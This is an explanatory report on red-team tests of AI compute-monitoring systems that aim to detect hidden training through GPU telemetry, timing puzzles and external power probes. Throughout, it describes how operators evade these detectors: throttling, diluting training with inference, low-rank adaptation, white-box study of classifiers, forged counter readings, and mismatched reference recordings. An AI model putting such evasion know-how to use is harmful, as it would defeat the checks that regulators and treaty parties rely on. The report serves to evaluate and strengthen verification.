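# Independent red-teaming of AI compute-monitoring systems: what has been tested and what reliance would require

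## What is a compute-monitoring system, and who would rely on one?

A compute-monitoring system combines sensors, software and procedures to produce evidence of what AI chips are doing, so that an outsider can check a statement about the chips without having to trust their owner. Draft treaties, export-control bills and plans for regulating cloud computing all rely on such systems, many of which nobody has built yet. In 2026, researchers began publishing tests in which they tried to fool parts of these systems.

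Suppose a company tells a regulator that one of its data centres only serves customers and trains no new models. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives this as an example of what AI companies might want to prove to outsiders. The company is the operator, which runs the chips and may have something to hide. The regulator is the verifier, which wants to know what the chips are doing and does not trust the operator's word. The claim is the exact statement at issue, such as "this site ran only inference this month".

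### Why training leaves traces

Inference means running a finished model without changing it. The chips process the input text through the model's layers to produce an answer, which engineers call a forward pass. Each training step also starts with a forward pass, but then adds two stages that inference lacks: a backward pass, which works out how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) would affect its errors, and an update, which adjusts the weights accordingly.

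A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. An operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it. However, the factor of three applies per unit of text, so a verifier who does not know how much text the chips processed cannot identify training from total energy use. The pattern of power use over time is more helpful. According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, training is easiest to recognize by its weight update, when the chip briefly draws less power, probably because memory speed limits this step.

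Training also leaves a trace in network traffic. AI models run mostly on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once. A server, which usually holds up to eight GPUs, is called a node, and many nodes on a fast network form a cluster. In large-scale training, copies of the model on different nodes each process different data and then exchange the results of their backward passes. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin put that exchange at about 1.3 terabytes per step, or on the order of 100 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. Copies that only serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other, and the text entering and leaving a group of 72 GPUs running inference is perhaps 1.4 megabytes a second. The difference is about five orders of magnitude, although some training methods narrow it considerably.

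### Five links

Turning such traces into an answer takes a chain of five links, and a failure at any of them spoils the result.

1. The claim. A system can confirm a claim correctly and still miss what the verifier cares about. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, is itself inference, as the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes, so "only inference" can be true of a site that is contributing to a training run.
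2. The sensor. Today's GPUs offer little telemetry (readings a chip reports about itself) that a distrustful outsider could accept, and a well-resourced owner can modify the chips, writes Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.
3. The path from sensor to verifier. Honest readings are worthless if someone can swap them in transit for readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want each reading signed with a key rooted in the hardware.
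4. The detector, usually a classifier that turns readings into a verdict. Their example of failure here is an operator who replaces it with a version that labels everything inference.
5. The decision. An alarm does not come with its cause attached. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists a covert violation, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray and a misjudgement by the checking software as possible causes of the same mismatch. If operators can always plead malfunction, the threat of detection loses its force.

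If five links each hold 95% of the time, independently, all five hold together only 77% of the time. Even that overstates the system's reliability, because an intelligent opponent chooses which link to attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a violator will target the part of a verification regime where detection is least likely, so the regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. (The paper adds that this ignores small violations spread over several parts.) The same reasoning applies to the five links. A classifier's published accuracy describes only the fourth link, and Rahman and Tajdari state that their figure holds only if the counter readings are genuine, the channel is authenticated and nobody has tampered with the classifier.

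### Kinds of evidence, and how they fit together

Chip telemetry is the power, temperature, memory and similar readings that a GPU reports about itself. An external power sensor, such as a probe clamped around a supply cable, measures the current from outside the chip. A network tap copies or samples passing traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting taps on a data centre's link to the outside world. Recomputation means re-running a fraction of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists it as one way to verify a treaty. Staff at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a good part of the literature on compute monitoring and also argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity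 or the software it runs. Location checks establish where a chip is through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip.

Baker and colleagues worked out how such pieces might together prove that a state is keeping to an agreement. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, and divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared work happened as declared, whether it complied with the rules, whether the known clusters did anything else on a large scale, and whether there are clusters that nobody declared. They identify six "layers", each a family of similar methods that can answer all four questions.

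| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Flaws are hard to fix after manufacture; one side may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Separate devices log traffic between chips for comparison with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings show whether declared work accounts for all the computing done | Imprecise; probably needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
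| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews | Staff accounts fail to agree | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | States collect their own evidence | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Unlike links in a chain, the layers are redundant, so a violator has to get past all of them. If each of six independent layers had only an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it about one time in 64. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, which is why three of them rely on people rather than equipment. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research has made substantial progress.

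Much of the published testing involves telling training from inference by power draw and similar readings. Baker and colleagues list this as a supplement rather than a layer, because the result is too coarse to fully answer any of the four questions. This complicates the opening example of the data centre.

Monitors on declared sites cannot detect undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and sorted their measures under three problems: watching the chips inside the regime, bringing newly made chips into it, and finding hidden ones. They found that the proposals concentrate on the first problem, and they expect the search for hidden chips to break down soonest as dangerous training requires less hardware. The chip-use checks discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also cover only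 monitored chips.

### Three adversaries

How much a monitoring system must withstand depends on who is trying to evade it. One possible adversary is a cloud tenant who rents GPU time and tries to disguise training as another workload. Rahman and Tajdari assume that such a tenant controls its own programs but not the machine's operating system or hardware. Under that assumption, the tenant can change its workload but can't tamper with the provider's sensors, so the provider can trust their readings.

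An operator who owns the hardware controls the full software stack, including the software that reads the telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that telemetry alone cannot be enough in this case, because the operator could forge or replay it. A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids this problem but requires physical access to the site and probably a continuous presence there.

Another possible adversary is a state with an intelligence service. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world. Such a state can attack supply chains, the construction of the site and the monitoring hardware, and it can practise in secret on a replica until an attack works reliably. The verifier may be just as dangerous to the operator, because it may want to use the monitoring equipment to steal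 models and data. A treaty member that cheats wants to stay unnoticed, which helps the defence. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds the expected gain, so a system with some gaps may still deter it.

### The terms of a test

The detection rate is the share of prohibited workloads that a system flags. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags permitted work, measured per observation or per unit of time. A system that watches a chip around the clock makes 2,880 half-minute observations a day, so one false alarm per thousand observations means about three per chip per day. Rahman and Tajdari's detector outputs a probability, and the user chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more prohibited workloads but also flags more permitted work. A regulator looking for covert training would therefore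 set a lower threshold than a cloud provider that wants to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

An evasion strategy is a change to a prohibited workload meant to make it look permitted. A held-out test runs the detector on strategies, models or chips that were absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained a detector on all but one of their families of strategies and tested it on the remaining family, to imitate an operator who invents a new strategy. The imitation is imperfect because the same team devised all the strategies. A red team is a group assigned to defeat a system in order to find its weaknesses. It is independent if its members did not build the system and would not benefit from its passing.

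### Who would rely on the output

Relying on a compute-monitoring system means acting on its output, or on a test report about it, without checking independently. Cloud providers would rely on such systems on behalf of governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would verify the notification before granting access to the chips. A disguised run that the provider's monitoring missed would escape oversight, while a false alarm may lead the provider to cut off a customer who did nothing wrong.

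Customers also have reason to check that the answers they receive come from the model they were promised. Baker and colleagues list supplying the promised model among the rules an agreement might contain when one state shares access to a model with others. If a substitution goes undetected, the customer may build on a weaker model than it agreed to, while a false alarm can cause a dispute with an honest supplier.

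Export-control authorities would rely on a compute-monitoring system for claims about where chips are. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which in mid-November 2026 was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, would make checks compulsory. The House committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

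The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Nvidia can build the mechanism, smugglers may be able to defeat it. A missed detection lets smuggled chips through, and a false alarm can hold up a lawful sale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, warns that broad restrictions push buyers towards Chinese alternatives.

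Treaty parties would have the most at stake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. Monitoring the chips starts with distinguishing inference from training. A state that relied on a wrong "all clear" would hold back while its rival trained in secret. False alarms could be as destructive. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if its members treat every technical fault as a breach, and points to the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

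Opinions differ widely on how far off a dependable system is. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported expert estimates for verification between states using mechanisms in the hardware, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

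## How well does a GPU's own telemetry reveal hidden training?

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough attempt so far to detect disguised training from a chip's own readings. Tajdari works at the University of Virginia, and Rahman works at MIRI, which has proposed an international halt that would need this kind of monitoring. Their results are encouraging, but some of their figures are more encouraging than others, and all of them depend on the chip's readings being accurate.

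Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters that Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports for every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation. The counters cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari read them once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the monitored program. An earlier system, built on a debugging tool, made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. The counters contain nothing about a model's weights or training data, so a company could share them without revealing its secrets.

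The experiments comprised 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip, and took about 117 GPU-hours. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 that were neither: physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips. Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised. The largest machines were single nodes with eight GPUs, and the largest model trained on them had 70 billion weights. The experiments took about 65 hours of wall-clock time, or less than three minutes per run on average, whereas the training that a treaty would restrict can last for months.

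### From readings to a verdict

The detector reduces the nine series of readings in each 30-second window to 166 numbers, called features. Most are plain statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each counter. Others describe the pattern over time: whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, how closely each reading resembles those of a few seconds earlier, and whether memory use is still growing or has levelled off.

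The patterns matter because levels alone can mislead. In a side experiment on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari looked at how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 non-training configurations, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so a rule based on that ratio would have wrongly flagged about a third of them.

A random forest then uses the features to classify each window. It consists of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a branching series of yes-or-no tests ("does power vary by more than this much?") and ends in a label. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes, and combining their labels gives a probability that the window shows training. A simpler method, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy compared with the forest's 98.2%, so much of the evidence lies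 in combinations of features.

The version intended for use has two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. The second separates training from inference. It leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed because an operator might otherwise fool it by running one chip at the levels typical of a different chip doing inference.

### Five rounds against themselves

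Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and retraining to test how well the detector works against an operator who is hiding something. In each round, they devised evasion strategies aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on examples of those strategies. In the fifth round, the attacker also had white-box access to the round-four classifier, meaning the attacker could examine its internals. The five rounds produced 20 families of strategies.

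After retraining, the classifier caught every family it had seen 100% of the time. This result is weaker than it sounds because a real operator will not supply samples in advance. Rahman and Tajdari tried to address this with a leave-one-strategy-out test, in which they held out each family in turn.

| Round | Class of evasion strategy | Detection rate before retraining | Detection rate after retraining, with the tested family held out |
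|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use, imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier strategies | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised work over GPUs | 71–100% | about 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

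The mean held-out detection rate is 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. Each of the four multi-GPU families has a detection rate of at least 99.6%.

These averages give every family equal weight, as if operators chose strategies at random. An operator who had read the paper would pick the family with the lowest detection rate, 42.6%. It combines white-box access with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of weights, and dilutes the training with inference. The other white-box family, which trains the full model, is caught 87.4% of the time. One of the first-round families evades detection more often than that without inside knowledge. It only changes how heavily the chip is used, and is caught 59.1% of the time.

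The held-out test also somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because related families stay in the training data when one is held out. The two white-box families are closely related, and the multi-GPU families are adapted from third-round strategies. A verifier facing a truly new idea would be closer to the table's third column, where the classifier is trained on earlier rounds but not the current one. In round three, a classifier trained on the two earlier rounds caught only about half of the new attacks. It did much better in round four, though many of that round's strategies recombined older ones.

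The multi-GPU result is still the most reassuring in the paper, because a classifier trained only on undisguised work caught 72–100% of those cases. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, which gives the operator one more thing to disguise. However, their nine counters do not include traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a node, so the classifier can only have detected it through its effects on measures such as power and utilization. A monitor that read NVLink traffic directly might do better.

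### What the 98.2% measures

Rahman and Tajdari describe their headline accuracy of 98.2% in two incompatible ways. In the abstract they apply it to "the whole corpus", but in the results section they call it the "non-adversarial, pre-hardening baseline". The figure must include the disguised runs, because according to a footnote it is based on 1,396 runs, and without the disguised ones there would have been at most 983.

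The 98.2% figure must also cover strategies that the classifier had already seen, because Rahman and Tajdari split the data for this test by run. No run appeared in both the training and the test data, but different runs of the same disguised workload could. The figure is therefore best read as accuracy on a mixture of honest work and known strategies. For honest work alone, they report 100% accuracy on new runs of the kinds of work in the training data and 97.6% on workloads that the classifier had never seen.

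The counts of distinct workloads don't agree either. The text gives 93 for training, 40 for inference and 19 for other work, which makes 152. The table lists 16 in the "other" category, and the methods section puts the total at 162. These discrepancies probably don't affect the conclusions, but an outside auditor would want the list of workloads settled before repeating anything. Gargiulo and Kulp have already mixed up the averages, giving 98.2% as the mean over the twenty held-out families where the original has 92.2%.

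The paper gives false alarms less attention than missed training, but they may be the bigger obstacle to using the detector as it stands. The false-alarm rate was 3.06%. If that is per 30-second window, like the accuracy figure, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 alarms a day. In the experiments, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but well over half of the runs in the corpus were training, so that share would not carry over to a site where training is rare. If one window in a hundred were training, about three alarms in four would be false.

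Watching for longer could reduce both false alarms and missed training. If the hardest family triggers an alarm in 43% of windows and permitted work in 3%, then over an hour, or 120 windows, hidden training would produce about 52 alarms and honest work about four, which would be easy to tell apart. But this holds only if the errors are more or less random. If the classifier misses some disguised runs throughout, or consistently mistakes one customer's inference for training, more hours of the same readings wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari report no detection rates for alarms accumulated over a long run, so it is hard to tell how serious a problem the 43% rate is.

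### An attacker who knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The LessWrong post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* disagrees, arguing that the operator would get access to the classifier as a condition of the agreement, because states that distrust each other will each want to inspect it before they accept its results. This seems right for treaties, but a cloud provider could keep its classifier secret from its tenants, at least for a while.

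If white-box access is the normal case, the 43–87% range is too optimistic. The fifth-round attackers studied the fourth-round classifier and cut its detection rate to as little as 6%. Rahman and Tajdari got the 43–87% after retraining the classifier, including one white-box family in its training data and testing it on the other. Nobody has tested the final classifier against an attacker who has studied it. Rahman and Tajdari want more white-box rounds to find out whether the classifier becomes more resistant or whether an attacker with white-box access can always evade detection.

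They also argue that diluting training or padding it with idle time would be uneconomic at the scale of frontier models. This is plausible, because hours a chip spends on camouflage are lost to training, but they did not measure how much training each strategy gave up. Cost would also deter some actors less than others. The forum post's author points out that an actor with non-economic motives can accept the expense and the delay.

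### The honest-counter assumption

In all of these experiments, the attackers changed what the GPU did but did not falsify its counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power counter on one desktop computer against a smart plug at the wall, using 13,571 pairs of readings across 49 workloads. For ordinary work, each extra watt that the GPU reported came with 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the counter is reasonably accurate on a machine that hasn't been tampered with.

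The smart plug also measured extra power use that the GPU's telemetry missed. Some evasion strategies kept the computer's main processor so busy that the system outside the GPU drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. This is one reason to add a power sensor outside the chip.

An operator who can alter the counters doesn't need any of the 20 families. It can control the detection rate by sending the verifier readings from an inference job. The conditions that Rahman and Tajdari attach to their result therefore amount to three hardware guarantees that a working monitor still needs. The first is a read path that the operator can't alter, for example through a protected part of the chip's firmware. The second is a signature that ties the readings to a one-time number, so that the operator can't replay old readings. The third is secure boot, which proves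 that the monitoring program, the classifier and the feature-computing code are the approved versions.

Rahman has since written in a Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, that weaknesses in Nvidia's software libraries, or in any operating system running alongside the workload, could let an evader insert false readings. The proposed follow-up would place its own sensors around GPUs, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

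The assumption is much easier to meet for a cloud provider, because its tenants normally cannot tamper with its readings. The provider could use a classifier like this one on existing chips, as long as it treated an alarm as a reason to look more closely. Nobody can yet deploy such a monitor against an operator that owns the machines.

### Measuring a chip that nobody trusts

Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues, by contrast, assume that in the worst case an adversary may control both the host computer and the GPU, so they don't use counters. Instead, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

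In one type of puzzle, which resembles Bitcoin mining, the GPU guesses inputs until one produces a sufficiently small output. If it makes *R* guesses a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait is 1/(*Rp*), so other work that halves *R* doubles the average wait. But the waits follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single slow answer doesn't show that the GPU is doing other work. Monfared and colleagues recommend using about 20 answers or more, and even 20 leave the average uncertain by around 22%. They also tried a chain of calculations that cannot run in parallel, which gives much steadier times, and large matrix multiplications, which compete for the circuits that AI models use.

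In their other method, the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments demands a calculation that has to go through the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, fetching it delays the answer. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network. When the team ran a model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, some of the data no longer fitted and the delay appeared.

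This memory test uses hardly any extra power, but it takes up a lot of memory. A common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the test would leave a quarter of that for permitted work. The other puzzles leave more memory free, but they run continuously, draw power and slow down the legitimate workload.

None of these methods detects training as such. Rahman and Tajdari cite the study under a title about detecting machine-learning training, but the AI workloads that competed with the puzzles were all inference, on a T4 and an H100. The puzzles reveal only that a chip is busy or its memory is full. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds, report no false-alarm or detection rates, and present their measurements as indications of use rather than proof. Their technique for recognizing which hardware answered a puzzle can identify the GPU model but not the individual chip, so an identical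 GPU elsewhere could have answered instead.

The two approaches can therefore test different claims. If an operator says its chips are idle, timed puzzles could show otherwise without any trusted hardware, once someone has worked out the error rates. If the operator says the chips run only inference, late answers don't reveal training, because chips running inference would also answer late. Telemetry can test that claim, but only after someone has secured the counters. Adding the puzzles would not remove that requirement, because they don't show whether the counter readings are genuine.

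### What nobody has tried

Rahman and Tajdari invited other researchers to attack their classifier and publish the strategies that worked. As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published such an attack or a replication of the original experiments.

The nearest thing to a replication is *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a separate study on a single GPU. Its verifier learned only the power pattern of training Llama language models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to that pattern, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further from it. This supports the idea that training has a recognizable rhythm, at least for similar language models. Nobody in the study tried to hide training, so it offers no evidence about evasion.

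*FLOP around and find out* did include an attacker, but it tested the related question of how much computing a training run has used. From telemetry on two linked V100 GPUs, the best estimator had a median error of 10.4%. Disguised workloads raised that to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator underestimated the total by 41%. With that error, a run that seemed to be exactly at a treaty's limit could have used 1.7 times the limit. Here too, one person acted as both attacker and defender for lack of time, although the author would have preferred a separate red team.

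Another limitation of Rahman and Tajdari's experiments is that the attackers worked only in PyTorch, a standard framework for building AI models. They never wrote their own low-level GPU code, which would give an operator finer control over what the chip does from moment to moment. A state or a large AI company employs specialists who write such code.

All the hardware came from Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips, with their own counters, and nobody knows how well the method would work on them. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight Nvidia GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. But many of the same programs ran on several models, so the classifier may have already seen the workloads it was tested on. A classifier trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

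No experiment used more than one node, either. The *TRACE artifact*, a set of code and results from another telemetry project, includes measurements from a cluster of several nodes. But its main collection of 20,284 cases is synthetic, and the project's documentation warns that a match with the expected labels shows internal consistency, not detection. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, another forum post, proposes that publicly funded clusters publish labelled telemetry from real training runs, beginning with Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 GPUs. This would provide data at a scale that individual researchers lack, but it would not test detection against someone trying to hide training.

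The range of permitted work is just as important, because permitted work causes the false alarms. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) develop a detector for the power readings of a whole data centre and note that other work with a training-like cycle also sets it off. This is weak evidence about a classifier that reads nine counters per chip, but it shows how permitted work can pass for training. Rahman and Tajdari list several kinds of ordinary work missing from their data, including inference for many users at once. A data centre that only serves customers does this all day, so the false-alarm rate for the most obvious honest operator is still unknown.

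## How well do power sensors outside the operator's control work?

A machine's operator can falsify its telemetry, but software on the machine cannot alter the readings of a coil that the verifier has clamped around the GPU's supply cable. To mislead such a sensor, the operator has to change what the chip does or interfere with the sensor or its wiring.

The verifier has to trust the sensor's installation rather than the chip, so something must prevent the operator from moving or replacing the sensor. Baker and colleagues consider this easier than securing the chips, because engineers can add sensors to existing machines and design them for security rather than speed. They suggest guarding the equipment with tamper-evident cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. However, precise results might require one sensor per data-centre chip, which would mean millions of sensors.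 One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The sensor also has to be in the right place. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the probe sat on the GPU's auxiliary supply cable and missed the current the card draws through its slot on the circuit board. This gap did not matter in the laboratory, but a treaty inspector would need to know every path by which power reaches a chip.

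Three studies published between September and November 2026 tested what a verifier could learn from power sensors outside the operator's control. All three assume that the operator can't tamper with the sensor, so they test the detector but not the installation.

### Recognizing training from one supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, which picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 NVL. They took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training. The recordings also cover 25 other conditions, such as sorting, copying memory and idling.

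Their detector is a two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari used on telemetry. It uses 30 features of the current's frequencies and timing, but not the current's size. On language models absent from its training data, it distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was still about 95% when the detector used only one reading in 256, so a deployed sensor could be much simpler than the laboratory one.

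During inference in these recordings, the models only read batches of text, whereas a chip that serves customers spends much of its time generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Leaving out generation may have made the test harder, since a training step starts with the same kind of reading pass. But it also means the 97% wasn't measured on a normal mix of customer requests.

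Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four evasion strategies on all 17 models. They tested each strategy on a detector trained only on ordinary work, and on a "hardened" detector that had learned from the other three strategies. On four of the models, they also measured how much each strategy slowed training, compared with undisguised training of all the model's weights.

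| Class of evasion strategy | Detection rate, trained on ordinary work only | Detection rate, hardened on the other three strategies | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals that reflect differences between the models. As with telemetry, the hardest case combines dilution with low-rank adaptation. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48–88% detection range with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari reported for a similar strategy. The comparison somewhat favors the power probe, because the telemetry attackers had studied the classifier they were trying to fool, while Gargiulo and Kulp do not describe tuning attacks against the probe in this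 way.

An additional "rescue rule" raised detection of the fourth strategy, diluted low-rank adaptation, to at least 98%. The rule looks for the brief dip in power during the weight update and can change a verdict of inference to one of training. Gargiulo and Kulp introduced it specifically to improve detection of this strategy, and they applied it only to recordings of this strategy. The 98% is therefore not a held-out result in the way the 48–88% is, which came from a forest trained without examples of the strategy.

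The rule might still catch other strategies, because its threshold was set using only ordinary recordings and the dip comes from training itself rather than from one disguise. But nobody has tried to evade it. It caused no false alarms on the recordings used to set its threshold, because the threshold was chosen to ensure that, but it did cause some when the threshold was set on one part of the recordings and tested on the rest. For a strategy that the designers have not anticipated, 48–88% remains the better guide.

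### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier of this kind has to learn what prohibited work looks like, and an operator can try to invent a version it hasn't learned. Kimpson tested the opposite approach, a "signature check". The operator declares every workload the chip will run, and the verifier records the current during each one. The detector then flags anything that differs from the recordings, so it needs no examples of training or evasion.

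The experiment used one H200 NVL GPU hosted by Amodo Design, which also provided Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 NVL. All the AI work used one model with 168 million weights, about a twenty-fourth the size of the smallest model in the earlier study. Kimpson recorded the GPU's current for 23.4 hours over several days. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

The detector is an isolation forest. It repeatedly splits the recorded five-second windows at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits, so they get higher scores. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a second set of permitted recordings. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

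This worked very well on the strategies tested. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five groups of disguised training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid stretches of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes among ordinary text generation. The monitor detected all 188 that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the stretch began, and Kimpson counted these as detected after checking that the alarm wasn't almost always on.

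All 188 belong to the same class, in which training and inference alternate on the chip. The strategies were also fixed in advance, so no attacker adjusted them in response to the detector. They don't include diluted low-rank adaptation, the strategy both earlier classifiers handled worst. The perfect score therefore can't show that a signature check is better than a classifier at the hardest known problem.

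The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and a verifier would mostly be watching chips in use. The chip generated text for only about 28 minutes, without an alarm, and read no prompts for other work on the test day. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour at the 95% confidence limit.

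The gap between permitted and prohibited work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in any hidden run was 0.658, which is 0.029 above the threshold of 0.629. The threshold itself moved by several hundredths when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it.

Kimpson also provided the first outside check of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, by rebuilding it from their published recordings. On their data, the rebuilt detector was 91% accurate rather than 97%, using a lower sampling rate and slightly fewer features. On Kimpson's recordings, the version trained only on ordinary work missed one of three hidden runs entirely. The hardened version caught all three, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training, so an operator that only serves customers would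 trigger false alarms continually. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain part of this, so the test doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that a detector trained on one set of recordings can fail on another in ways its builders can't predict.

Unlike a classifier's alarm, an alarm from the signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. The score doesn't show whether that was hidden training or a physics simulation that somebody forgot to list. On undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This is the right behaviour under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, because anything undeclared is at least worth asking about. For a commercial data centre that runs many models and takes on new customers every week, keeping the declaration complete could be a lot of work. Kimpson didn't test how the set of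 recordings would have to grow.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends entirely on recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. One part of the reference trains the detector to recognize permitted work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. This dependence is a weakness because the verifier has to make both parts on the operator's chips, where the operator controls the software.

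Some mistakes in the reference make the monitor useless but are easy for the verifier to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

The more dangerous failure occurred when idle time was missing from the first part but present in the second. The detector gave the unfamiliar idle time high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, and hidden training scored below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so to the verifier it looked like a monitor on an honest site. This failure doesn't require cheating, since an inspector could cause it by forgetting to record one workload at the right moment.

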